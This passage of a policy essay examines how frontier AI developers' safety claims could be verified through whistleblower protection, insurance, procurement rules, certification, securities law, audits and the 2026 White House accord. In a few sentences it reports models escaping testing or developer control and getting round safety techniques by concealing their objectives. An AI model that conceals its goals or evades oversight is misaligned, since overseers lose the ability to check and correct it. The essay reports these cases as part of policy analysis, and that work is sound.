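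Employees know more than testers do, but they can be wrong. An engineer may see one alarming test and not the later work that explained it. Some employees have grievances, and some will have done their jobs badly for reasons unrelated to safety. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague on the basis of sex, which she denies. Outsiders probably can't tell who is right.

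The law shouldn't require whistleblowers to have pure motives, because a resentful engineer's test logs are as good as anyone else's. An agency can treat the accusation as a reason to investigate and then rely on the records it finds. The law also shouldn't punish honest mistakes, since few people would come forward if every report had to prove correct. California's requirement of reasonable cause is a sensible compromise because it protects mistaken employees without protecting those who invent accusations.

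The recipient still has to understand the report. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* notes that if an employee says a model has escaped its developer's control, the state must be able to understand the claim and test whether it is true. California's attorney general has announced plans to hire an AI expert. Even with good staff, the office may not be able to do much about a danger that breaks no law, because, as LawAI points out, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene. An employee could therefore risk a career to give a warning that the state may be unable to act on.

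## Insurance, procurement and liability protection as rewards for verified claims

A developer may gain very little from opening its records to auditors, letting its employees speak freely and paying outsiders to attack its models, because few customers can tell a well-tested model from the rest. Insurers, government buyers and legislators could change this by rewarding developers that prove their claims. Investors also give developers a reason to be accurate, because a company that sells shares to the public may have to compensate them for a false statement.

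### From audit to premium

An insurer that covers a developer's liability pays when the developer's models harm people, so it has its own reason to find out how careful the developer is. Buying a policy might go like this:

1. Company B asks for $100 million of cover for one year.
2. The insurer asks for evidence, such as test records, a list of past incidents and an audit report.
3. If B offers none, the insurer assumes a 5% chance of having to pay the full amount. Its expected cost is $5 million, and it charges $6 million to cover expenses and profit.
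4. If B instead pays $1 million for an audit that persuades the insurer the chance is 2%, the premium falls to $2.4 million.
5. The insurer writes B's promises into the policy. If B promises to test every model for two weeks and then skips a test, the insurer may refuse to pay.

B saves $3.6 million on the premium, or $2.6 million after paying the auditor. A developer whose audit would reveal a risk of 5% or more has no reason to pay for one, so insurers can treat a missing audit as a sign of higher risk.

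Insurance can also make B less careful, a problem called moral hazard, because B no longer bears the first $100 million of damage. Insurers limit this by making B pay part of each loss, monitoring B's conduct and refusing cover to companies that won't follow safety rules. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) examines when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Some insurers have enforced private safety codes and paid for safety research. Others have underpriced their policies to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to avoid liability by complying superficially or hiding information.

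Trout concludes that insurers can do the most good where an accident would be catastrophic and would hurt people who aren't customers, because customers already punish companies for faulty products. Frontier AI fits that description, but Trout doubts that insurers will provide this benefit without government intervention. He works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though it didn't fund the research.

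### Risks that insurers struggle to price

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses six criteria to judge whether private insurers can cover a risk. Everyday AI mistakes meet these criteria much better than catastrophes do.

| Criterion | A shop's AI agent promises wrong refunds | A frontier model helps criminals shut down a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Mostly | Partly, since criminals choose when to attack |
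| Insurers can estimate likelihood and size | Yes, after some months of records | Hardly, with so few past cases |
| Losses are independent | Usually, unless many shops share a faulty model | No, one attack could hurt thousands of businesses |
| The largest loss has a limit | Yes | No practical limit |
| Both sides can accept the premium | Yes | Only for a small part of the damage |
| Cover doesn't invite carelessness or deliberate harm | Manageable if the shop pays part of each loss | Difficult, since the developer couldn't pay for most of the damage anyway |

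The shortage of data will last. If each of six frontier developers has a 2% chance of a large claim in a year, an insurer that covers all six can expect about one large claim every eight years. By then the developers will have replaced their models many times. Insurers therefore have to rely on experts' judgement, which makes audits more valuable to them, but they will need a very long time to learn whether developers with good audits cause fewer losses.

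Leung and colleagues worry most about the independence criterion. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who argued that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but can't readily price an AI provider's mistake that harms many policyholders at once. If 1,000 insured companies build products on B's model, one fault could produce 1,000 claims in the same week.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for an AI insurance industry, estimates that catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not overwhelm them, and considers larger ones nearly uninsurable. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic similarly warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s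 S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Much smaller losses can also exceed a company's cover. Anthropic's insurance didn't pay all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026).

Because a policy has a limit, its price reflects only part of the possible loss. A safeguard that halved the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, would reduce the public's expected loss by $25 million a year. B's insurer would never pay more than $100 million, so its expected cost would fall by only $50,000 a year. If the safeguard cost $1 million, a discount on the premium would cover only a small part of it. Ordinary insurance therefore gives developers little reward for proving that they prevent disasters, although it does reward proof that they prevent frequent,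 moderate losses.

Trout would address this by requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes. He favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it owns and that covers only itself. Members of a mutual share one another's losses, so each has a reason to want the others inspected. American nuclear plant operators own a mutual that has used ratings from the industry's own inspectors to set premiums. Frontier developers would find this harder because they compete fiercely and wouldn't want rivals to learn their secrets.

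### AI insurance in 2026

Many businesses have had AI cover without knowing it, because their ordinary policies didn't mention AI. Insurers are now ending this "silent" cover. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. Two of them remove cover for bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI. Verisk's broad definition of generative AI includes any model trained on data that can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The insurer Berkley has gone further, with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals.

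Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that it was still unclear how many insurers had adopted the exclusions. A lawyer it interviewed expected them to spread rapidly, but said that an insurer with aggressive exclusions could lose customers to one that covered the risk and charged extra. A Verisk executive who helped write the forms argued that without exclusions some insurers would refuse to cover these businesses at all. The law firm Fenwick finds that insurers are excluding AI risks more often than they are explicitly covering them.

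Excluding AI from insurance policies could help or hurt verification. An insurer that doesn't know it is covering AI doesn't ask for evidence about it. Once the insurer excludes AI, a business must either go without cover or buy a separate policy from an insurer that will ask for evidence. If most businesses go without, nobody gains a new reason to check developers' claims. In their 2026 audit proposal, Brundage and colleagues urged governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions, whether or not they grant them.

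A small market for insurance that explicitly covers AI has developed alongside the exclusions. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold protection against declining model performance since 2018, and Armilla launched AI liability cover with backing from the Lloyd's market in April 2025. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, 14 of them AI-specific products. They treat the amount of cover they found as an upper limit because they relied largely on insurers' public statements, and the contracts may cover less than advertised.

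AIUC comes closest to basing insurance on an audit. Fortune (2025) reported at the company's launch in July 2025 that it planned to provide insurance, audits and certification for AI agents, and that its investors included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers problems such as false answers, unauthorised actions and leaked data. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, obtained both a certificate and insurance, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. In the same article, AIUC's chief executive said that leading insurers were confident in the approach. He has a commercial interest in it, so records showing that certified agents cause fewer losses would be better evidence.

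Combining the roles in one company could make certification stricter, because a certifier that pays claims loses money when it approves a bad product. But if other insurers pay the claims and the certifier earns fees for certificates, it may be tempted to approve products too easily, like any auditor that depends on its clients for income. The standard covers businesses' everyday use of agents, so a certificate wouldn't show whether a frontier developer's model could help someone build a weapon.

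### Verification as a condition of sale

A public buyer can refuse to purchase a product until someone independent has checked the seller's claims. The US government already does this for computer security through its FedRAMP programme, which has long relied on accredited outside assessors to examine cloud services before federal agencies use them.

Defence contractors, by contrast, often graded their own cybersecurity. In 2021 one of them, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. In 2022 a consultant told the company that its true score was −142, but the company didn't correct its report until three months after receiving a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million to settle the case in 2025. That November the Pentagon began phasing in a rule that will require many contractors to obtain an outside assessment.

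Selling to the government also increases the penalties a developer can face for lying. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. An employee who exposes the lie can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. A developer that falsely certified its safeguards to win a federal contract could therefore owe far more than the $1 million maximum under California's SB 53.

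Brundage and colleagues want public buyers to require audits of frontier developers, with the strictest requirements for health and defence. They also want government contracts to require insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Two of the paper's contributors worked at AIUC, which might sell that insurance.

Buyers in a hurry may waive such conditions. An agency that needs the best available model next month has few possible suppliers, and if none has passed an audit, it will probably buy anyway. The Pentagon's cybersecurity rule lets senior officials grant waivers. A 2024 California bill would have stopped state agencies from buying automated decision systems until the state had written a procurement standard. Governor Newsom vetoed it, saying it would delay critical projects and make them more expensive, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).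 Officials can't sensibly stop all purchases while they write a standard, but they could publish every waiver with the reason and the name of the person who approved it.

Governments also use their buying power for other ends. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. An auditor would struggle to test neutrality. In February 2026 he said he had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to allow some lawful uses, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

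A government may reasonably refuse a product whose seller restricts its use, and the dispute wasn't about whether anyone had verified Anthropic's claims. Still, other developers could conclude that agreeing to the buyer's terms matters more than proving a model safe.

The reward may also be too small. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic and three other developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue was about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or $200 million every two or three days. Public purchasing will influence such a company much more if hospitals, banks and other large customers copy the government's conditions.

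### A certificate as a shield in court

In California, anyone who carelessly injures another person can normally be held responsible in court. The March 2025 draft of SB 813 would have created an exception for AI. Private bodies designated by the attorney general would have certified AI products, and certification at the time of an injury would have blocked claims for personal injury or property damage, except claims of intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield".

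The case for the shield rests on four premises:

1. Developers dislike the risk of lawsuits enough to accept outside checks in return for protection.
2. Independent experts can update safety rules faster than legislators can.
3. The certifiers will enforce those rules strictly.
4. Certification will make developers more careful than the threat of lawsuits does.

The first two are plausible. Large damages awards are hard to predict, and a group of academics and civil society experts who supported the bill argued that AI changes too quickly for ordinary regulation. The third is much weaker. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards. Each certifier would have audited its own independence, and the attorney general couldn't have changed the certifiers' plans. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, considered itself one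 of the few organisations qualified to become a certifier.

The fourth premise fails if certifiers miss a failing that victims could otherwise have sued over. For example, a $1 million safeguard might cut the chance of causing $100 million of injuries from 5% to 3%. Installing it would reduce a developer's expected liability by $2 million if victims could sue. A certified developer is protected from those suits, so it has no financial reason to install the safeguard unless the certifier requires it.

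The draft would have protected a certified product's users as well as its developer. In the committee's example, a company buys a certified system for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars kills a pedestrian, the family can't recover damages from the company or the developer. Opponents added that the protection would have continued even while the attorney general was removing the certifier for breaking the rules.

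Supporters could answer that lawsuits are a poor deterrent for AI. A victim may be unable to prove which decision caused the harm, and a catastrophe could bankrupt the developer before anyone is paid. It might then be worth giving up some lawsuits in exchange for inspections before an accident, but only if certifiers find the problems. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that courts can already consider whether a company met good safety standards. A strong certificate would therefore help an honest developer even without a liability shield, and a law forcing courts to respect certificates would be needed only for weak ones.

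A liability shield can also undermine insurance. Once victims can't sue B, B's insurer no longer pays for their injuries, so the insurer has less reason to ask for evidence or charge more for poor safeguards.

#### How the shield disappeared

The bill's author, Jerry McNerney, agreed in April 2025 to replace the full defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. The presumption would protect only developers, and contrary evidence could rebut it. This was a much smaller reward, because an injured person who claims negligence normally has to prove it anyway.

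The weaker version stalled too. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned of unknown but potentially significant costs for the state justice department, and BillTrack50 records that the bill was held in committee on 23 May. By January 2026, the provisions listed in an analysis by the state's Office of Senate Floor Analyses no longer included liability protection. The analysis doesn't explain the change. The most likely reason is opposition from consumer lawyers, children's advocates and technology companies, though cost may have contributed. The Senate passed the new version in January by 31 to 7, according to LegiScan.

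SB 813 as enacted leaves hiring a certifier optional, and removing the shield gave developers less reason to do so. TechNet, a technology trade group that had also opposed the 2025 draft, complained that the January version "lacks clear incentives".

### What developers owe investors

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. It had sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity* (2026). American securities law now applies to what it tells investors in several ways:

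- Investors can sue over a false or misleading statement in the prospectus if it concerned something important to a reasonable investor. They don't have to prove that Anthropic knew it was false.
- Anti-fraud rules also cover later statements that investors rely on, potentially including a transparency report or a blog post. Here investors must show that the company lied knowingly or recklessly.
- Anthropic has to publish regular financial reports. It must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, with a narrow exception for national security and public safety.

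If a false safety claim in the prospectus caused the shares to fall 10% below the offer price, investors could in principle claim about $8.1 billion, more than 8,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. Anthropic could reduce that amount by proving that something else caused part of the fall. Investors could not claim anything if they had not lost money, no matter how dangerous the false claim was.

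Securities law also discourages companies from describing past events as mere possibilities. In 2023 an appeals court let investors sue Facebook for warning that someone could misuse people's data when this had already happened. Anthropic's prospectus describes models that escaped testing, as Almazora reported in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (2026). According to Nolan, Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result."

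Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers harms only if they might cost Anthropic money. A hospital attacked with the help of Anthropic's model couldn't use investors' rights to recover its losses unless it had also bought shares. Investors may not mind a danger to other people, and a warning that a model could be dangerous also suggests it is powerful. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day despite more than 90 pages of risk disclosures.

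The threat of lawsuits can discourage candour as well as lying. Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation." A company gets some protection in court from a long list of general warnings, but investors could try to disprove a precise claim about its safeguards. Shareholders who want more openness may have little power to demand it, because Anthropic's governance could make its directors difficult to replace, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

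Insurers of directors and officers might press companies for better evidence. The law firm Jones Day (2026) says these policies may cover investors' claims that a company overstated its AI's abilities. An insurer facing such claims has a reason to check the company's statements before selling it a policy, but it could instead exclude AI from its coverage, as Berkley did.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so unlike most listed companies, it must report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct materially affects. Chakravorti says that its disclosures so far describe effort rather than results, and proposes a "Public Risk Statement" covering costs to people outside the company. The statement would identify who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Delaware doesn't require an outside audit of the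 existing report, and without one the new statement would also be self-reported.

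## Combining the mechanisms into a working regime

At the end of 2026, no government has all the mechanisms in place. The European Commission can demand evidence from frontier developers and fine them, but it has no finished standard for testing their models. Illinois will require audits from 2028 but will not license the auditors. California will license auditors, but hiring one will be voluntary for developers.

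### The sample claim in a full regime

Suppose Company B wants to write in its transparency report, "Before release we tested this model for help with cyberattacks, and our safeguards keep the risk below our published threshold." In a country with every mechanism, B and its checkers might go through these steps:

1. A standards body writes the test method, including who attempts the attacks, with what tools and for how long. To keep companies from shaping the definition of "safe", the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) recommends that no industry money should fund this work. Developers would pay for shared testing equipment instead. A government laboratory keeps the test exercises secret so that nobody can train a model on them.

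2. B records its limit before testing starts: the safeguards may fail in at most 1% of attempts. It then publishes the limit, the model's version and the results. The model solved 40 of 100 hacking exercises with its safeguards off. With them on, testers got through in 2 of 1,000 attempts, which is enough to be 95% confident that the failure rate in this test is below 0.7%.

3. An auditor reads the unredacted logs, repeats some of the attacks, interviews the testers and looks for tests that B ran but didn't report. Brundage and colleagues would let B correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. The auditor publishes those conclusions, the assurance level and a list of anything it couldn't see.

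4. An accreditation body picks the auditor by lottery, pays it from a levy on all developers and repeats a sample of its work. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit modelled on the American accounting board. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

5. The auditor's finding lapses if B changes the model, its tools or its safeguards, or if a serious incident occurs. In June, B connects the model to a new tool, and a retest finds that 15 of 1,000 attacks succeed. B has to repair the safeguards or withdraw the claim.

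6. An agency can demand B's records and test the model itself. It steps in if an incident report, an employee or an outside researcher contradicts B, or if the auditor reports that B withheld something.

7. If B hides the June result and keeps advertising the old one, the agency fines it a share of its revenue. B's insurer may also refuse to pay for damage from a later attack.

B's published claim is now much narrower than its original one, but it may still be alarming. If the safeguards fail 0.2% of the time, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about an 86% chance of getting through at least once. Somebody has to decide whether 1% is an acceptable limit, and checking B's records won't settle that.

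### Removing one part at a time

Suppose B could gain $200 million from a false claim and would pay $600 million if an authority punished it. The auditor has a 75% chance of discovering that the claim is false, employees have a 40% chance of exposing it, and incident reports have a one-in-three chance of revealing it. If these chances are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the three reveals the false claim. The authority can then prove its case 90% of the time, and it acts on 80% of the cases it can prove. B therefore pays the penalty about 65% of the time, so the expected penalty is about $389 million, which is more than B would gain by lying.

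The numbers are invented, but they show which parts can cover for one another.

| Missing part | Gap that reopens | Assumed effect | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test standard | The claim is too vague to test | Chance of proof falls to 30% | $130 million |
| Auditor | Nobody outside sees the evidence that can't be public | Only employees and incident reports remain | $259 million |
| Licensing and independent payment | The checker depends on the checked | Auditor's chance of exposing the claim falls to 15% | $285 million |
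| Incident reports | Failures stay hidden | Only the auditor and employees remain | $367 million |
| Protection for employees | Failures stay hidden | Only the auditor and incident reports remain | $360 million |
| Authority with a duty to act | A false claim costs nothing | Chance of action falls to 20% | $97 million |
| Large penalty | A false claim costs nothing | Maximum falls to $1 million | $0.6 million |

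Removing the standard, the active authority or the large penalty makes lying profitable. Lying stays unprofitable if only one way of discovering the truth is lost, because the others still work. But if the auditor and employee protection both disappear, the expected penalty falls to $144 million and B gains by lying.

The real chances depend on each other. An auditor learns less from employees who fear for their jobs, so removing their protection also weakens the audit. An auditor that isn't independent may also do more harm than the table suggests, because customers will trust its report.

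Two parts of the regime, the duty to publish and the rule that findings lapse, don't fit into the table. Without the duty to publish, B could avoid making any precise claim, so there would be no false statement to punish. If findings didn't lapse, B could keep using its good report after June, because the report would still be accurate about the older version.

### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that each company should set up:

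1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They should also keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff and auditors and makes sure that the company acts on them.

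The pact's wording was weak. The signatories said only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (2026), Connor Martin, who used to help the US Treasury negotiate binding national security agreements with companies, calls those words unfalsifiable. The companies used "will" only when they promised to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices.

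On 3 December, the companies agreed on dates with Trump's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance, according to White House wording quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026).

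The dates are an improvement, since a journalist can check whether a company has an auditor on 1 January by asking for the auditor's name. The promise about the board is still hard to break, because the company promises only to aim to hold a meeting and can keep that promise without holding one.

| Question | What the accord and the December dates settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Each company writes minimum internal standards | A common test or pass mark |
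| Auditor independence | The auditor comes from outside the company | Who counts as independent, who is qualified, and how the company may pay |
| Publication | The board committee receives the auditor's reports | Whether anybody else sees them |
| Finishing | Companies have a date for hiring and a target for the board's review | When the auditor must report |
| Penalties | None | What happens to a company that breaks its promise |

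If B had signed the accord, its auditor would judge B's cyber safeguards against B's own standards and report to B's board. The public might learn only that B had an auditor. The auditor could also start work a month before the internal standards were due, and if it helped B write them, it would later be checking its own advice.

Other laws may supply some of the missing penalties. If B falsely told customers that an independent auditor had approved its safeguards, the Federal Trade Commission could investigate it for deception. Investors could sue a listed signatory, such as Meta or Anthropic, over a material false statement about its compliance. A company can avoid both risks by saying very little, which the accord allows.

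The task force may do more about incidents. It held its first official meeting on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Such a system could catch the near misses that state laws leave out. The task force's leaders warned that they wouldn't tolerate "delayed notification", but they didn't discuss any new rules at the first meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late.

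### Starting voluntarily and codifying later

Speed is the best argument for starting with voluntary audits. If the six companies keep their promise, they will have auditors a year before Illinois can require any. Those auditors can find out which records they need and which tests work before legislators write either into law. The signatories left room for such laws in the accord, which includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start".

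Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more definite sequence in July. He called for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required for release in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

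Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, also thinks self-regulation can work. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), he expects the task force to let the six companies form a self-regulating body and then consider whether that body needs backing from the executive or Congress. But he warns that nobody will trust the companies if they define safety, choose what to measure and decide who judges them. The new body would start with six members, while FINRA has thousands and an independent board. He would add hospitals, banks, government laboratories and public-interest groups, which could object publicly when the companies ignored their advice.

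Martin's main objection is that the accord doesn't change companies' financial incentives. A company will move staff and computing power to safety only if doing so earns as much as using them to build a better model. The Associated Press also found that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had previously committed to them. The voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023, which Martin considers more detailed, didn't prevent the incidents of 2026.

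Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the harm. Nguyen argued in September, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* (2026), that voluntary commitments were a start but that real safety would require enforceable standards and independent oversight.

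"Later" may also never come, as Trump opposes federal legislation. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technology had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was elusive. A supporter of the accord can reply that a voluntary audit is better than waiting for a law that Congress won't pass. That is a good reason to welcome the audits, but it does little to justify weakening state laws that already bind the companies.

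Europe's Code of Practice shows how a voluntary start can be backed by law. Developers choose whether to sign, but the AI Act applies to them either way, and the Commission can fine those that break it. In an American version, Congress could set a deadline, for example by making audits compulsory in 2028 unless every large developer has published an audit summary by the end of 2027. This would give companies a reason to make the voluntary version work.

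### What to build while standards are immature

Governments can start by forbidding lying, protecting employees, requiring reports of escapes and giving auditors access to records, because none of these steps needs an agreed pass mark. A common reporting format could follow quickly. Auditors can already check whether B kept its own promises.

Pass marks should come later and cover one risk at a time. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' work on regulator design, the science of frontier assessment is not settled. Models outgrow benchmarks, and developers don't report how uncertain their results are. The Center for Democracy and Technology adds that people disagree about which risks matter most and how they might arise. A committee that sets a pass mark too early could officially approve a dangerous model.

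California has partly followed this order. Its "trust but verify" approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). In the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 as a first step but say more should follow. California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

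The regime also has to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make models improve very quickly. A yearly audit would then be far too slow, and automatic monitoring and the power to demand an immediate retest would become more urgent than a carefully negotiated standard.

Building the easy parts first is dangerous because reports and audits may satisfy the public while the penalty stays at $1 million and nobody sets a limit on risk. Legislators can reduce this danger by putting a review date in the first law, as California did when it required yearly advice on which developers to cover.

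### One audit or several

A large developer may soon need many audits. Illinois will require one every year, the accord calls for another, and Europe's Code of Practice requires independent assessments in some circumstances, as Tech Policy Press notes. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

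If five jurisdictions each audited six developers, auditors would have to do 30 audits a year instead of six. The developers could afford $1 million per audit, but there may not be enough qualified auditors, and each extra team increases the risk that secrets leak. Mutual recognition, in which each jurisdiction accepts audits done under the others' rules, would avoid much of this work.

Repeated audits have some value, however. If one audit has a 70% chance of finding a serious problem, two independent ones have a 91% chance between them. The second adds much less if both teams rely on the same records that B selected. The laws also cover different things, so an audit of whether B obeyed the Illinois Act can't establish whether B reduced the wider systemic risks that the European law covers.

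Getting governments to trust each other is harder than getting them to agree on a common form. The Council on Foreign Relations writers expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to resist an industry-funded American body. If each country had to accept the others' auditors, developers could look for the most lenient one. Nguyen suggests letting allies such as the UK's AI Security Institute take part and comment on standards from the start.

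Under one workable compromise, jurisdictions would share the evidence but make their own decisions. A single accredited team would run the expensive cyber tests and store the records securely at B's offices. Each jurisdiction would apply its own law to the results and could repeat a sample of the tests. Each would recognise only accreditation bodies that inspect their auditors and publish how many they discipline. National security would still be an obstacle, because tests may reveal attacks that one government won't share with another. A body with early access to every company's models would also be a prime target for foreign spies.

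### Which companies to cover

Compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. A $1 million audit would take 10% of annual revenue at a company that earns $10 million and 0.25% at one that earns $400 million. Yet both companies fall below the American revenue threshold.

A regime could use different thresholds for different duties. Whether a developer must file regular paperwork, and how large a fine it can face, could depend on its revenue, while whether it needs a cyber test and an audit could depend on its model's abilities. A small company with a very capable model could pay a reduced fee, with the levy on larger developers covering the rest.

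Computing power is a convenient proxy for a model's capability, but it becomes less reliable as developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it. Brundage and colleagues instead define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. That definition adjusts as AI improves, but a developer may not know before training whether its model will qualify. A model would also stop qualifying as rivals improved, even though it would be just as useful to a criminal as before.

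### Federal and state rules

Opponents of state AI laws argue that companies shouldn't have to follow 50 different sets of rules, and members of Congress have tried to preempt, or override, those laws. The complaint is reasonable in principle, but so far the state laws on frontier models conflict only modestly. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around the same three subjects: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Where their deadlines differ, a developer can usually satisfy all of them by meeting the shortest.

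A federal system could test models using classified knowledge, negotiate with other governments and cover developers in every state, but the existing federal arrangements lack the necessary powers. Trump's June order let agencies spend up to 30 days examining the models with the strongest cyber abilities, but participation is voluntary and the agencies can't block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

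If Congress preempted the state laws and left only this review and the accord, B would no longer have to publish a framework or report serious incidents. States couldn't use their frontier AI laws to punish B for false claims, and the Illinois audit would be canceled before it began. Congress could avoid this by setting a federal minimum and letting states add to it. If companies insisted on a single set of rules, Congress could wait to preempt each state duty until an equally strict federal one was in force.

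Leaving some room for the states is also useful to federal lawmakers. Singer and colleagues argue that California's experience can give them evidence about what works. Illinois will produce similar evidence about compulsory audits, but not before 2028, which is too late for a federal law written in 2027.
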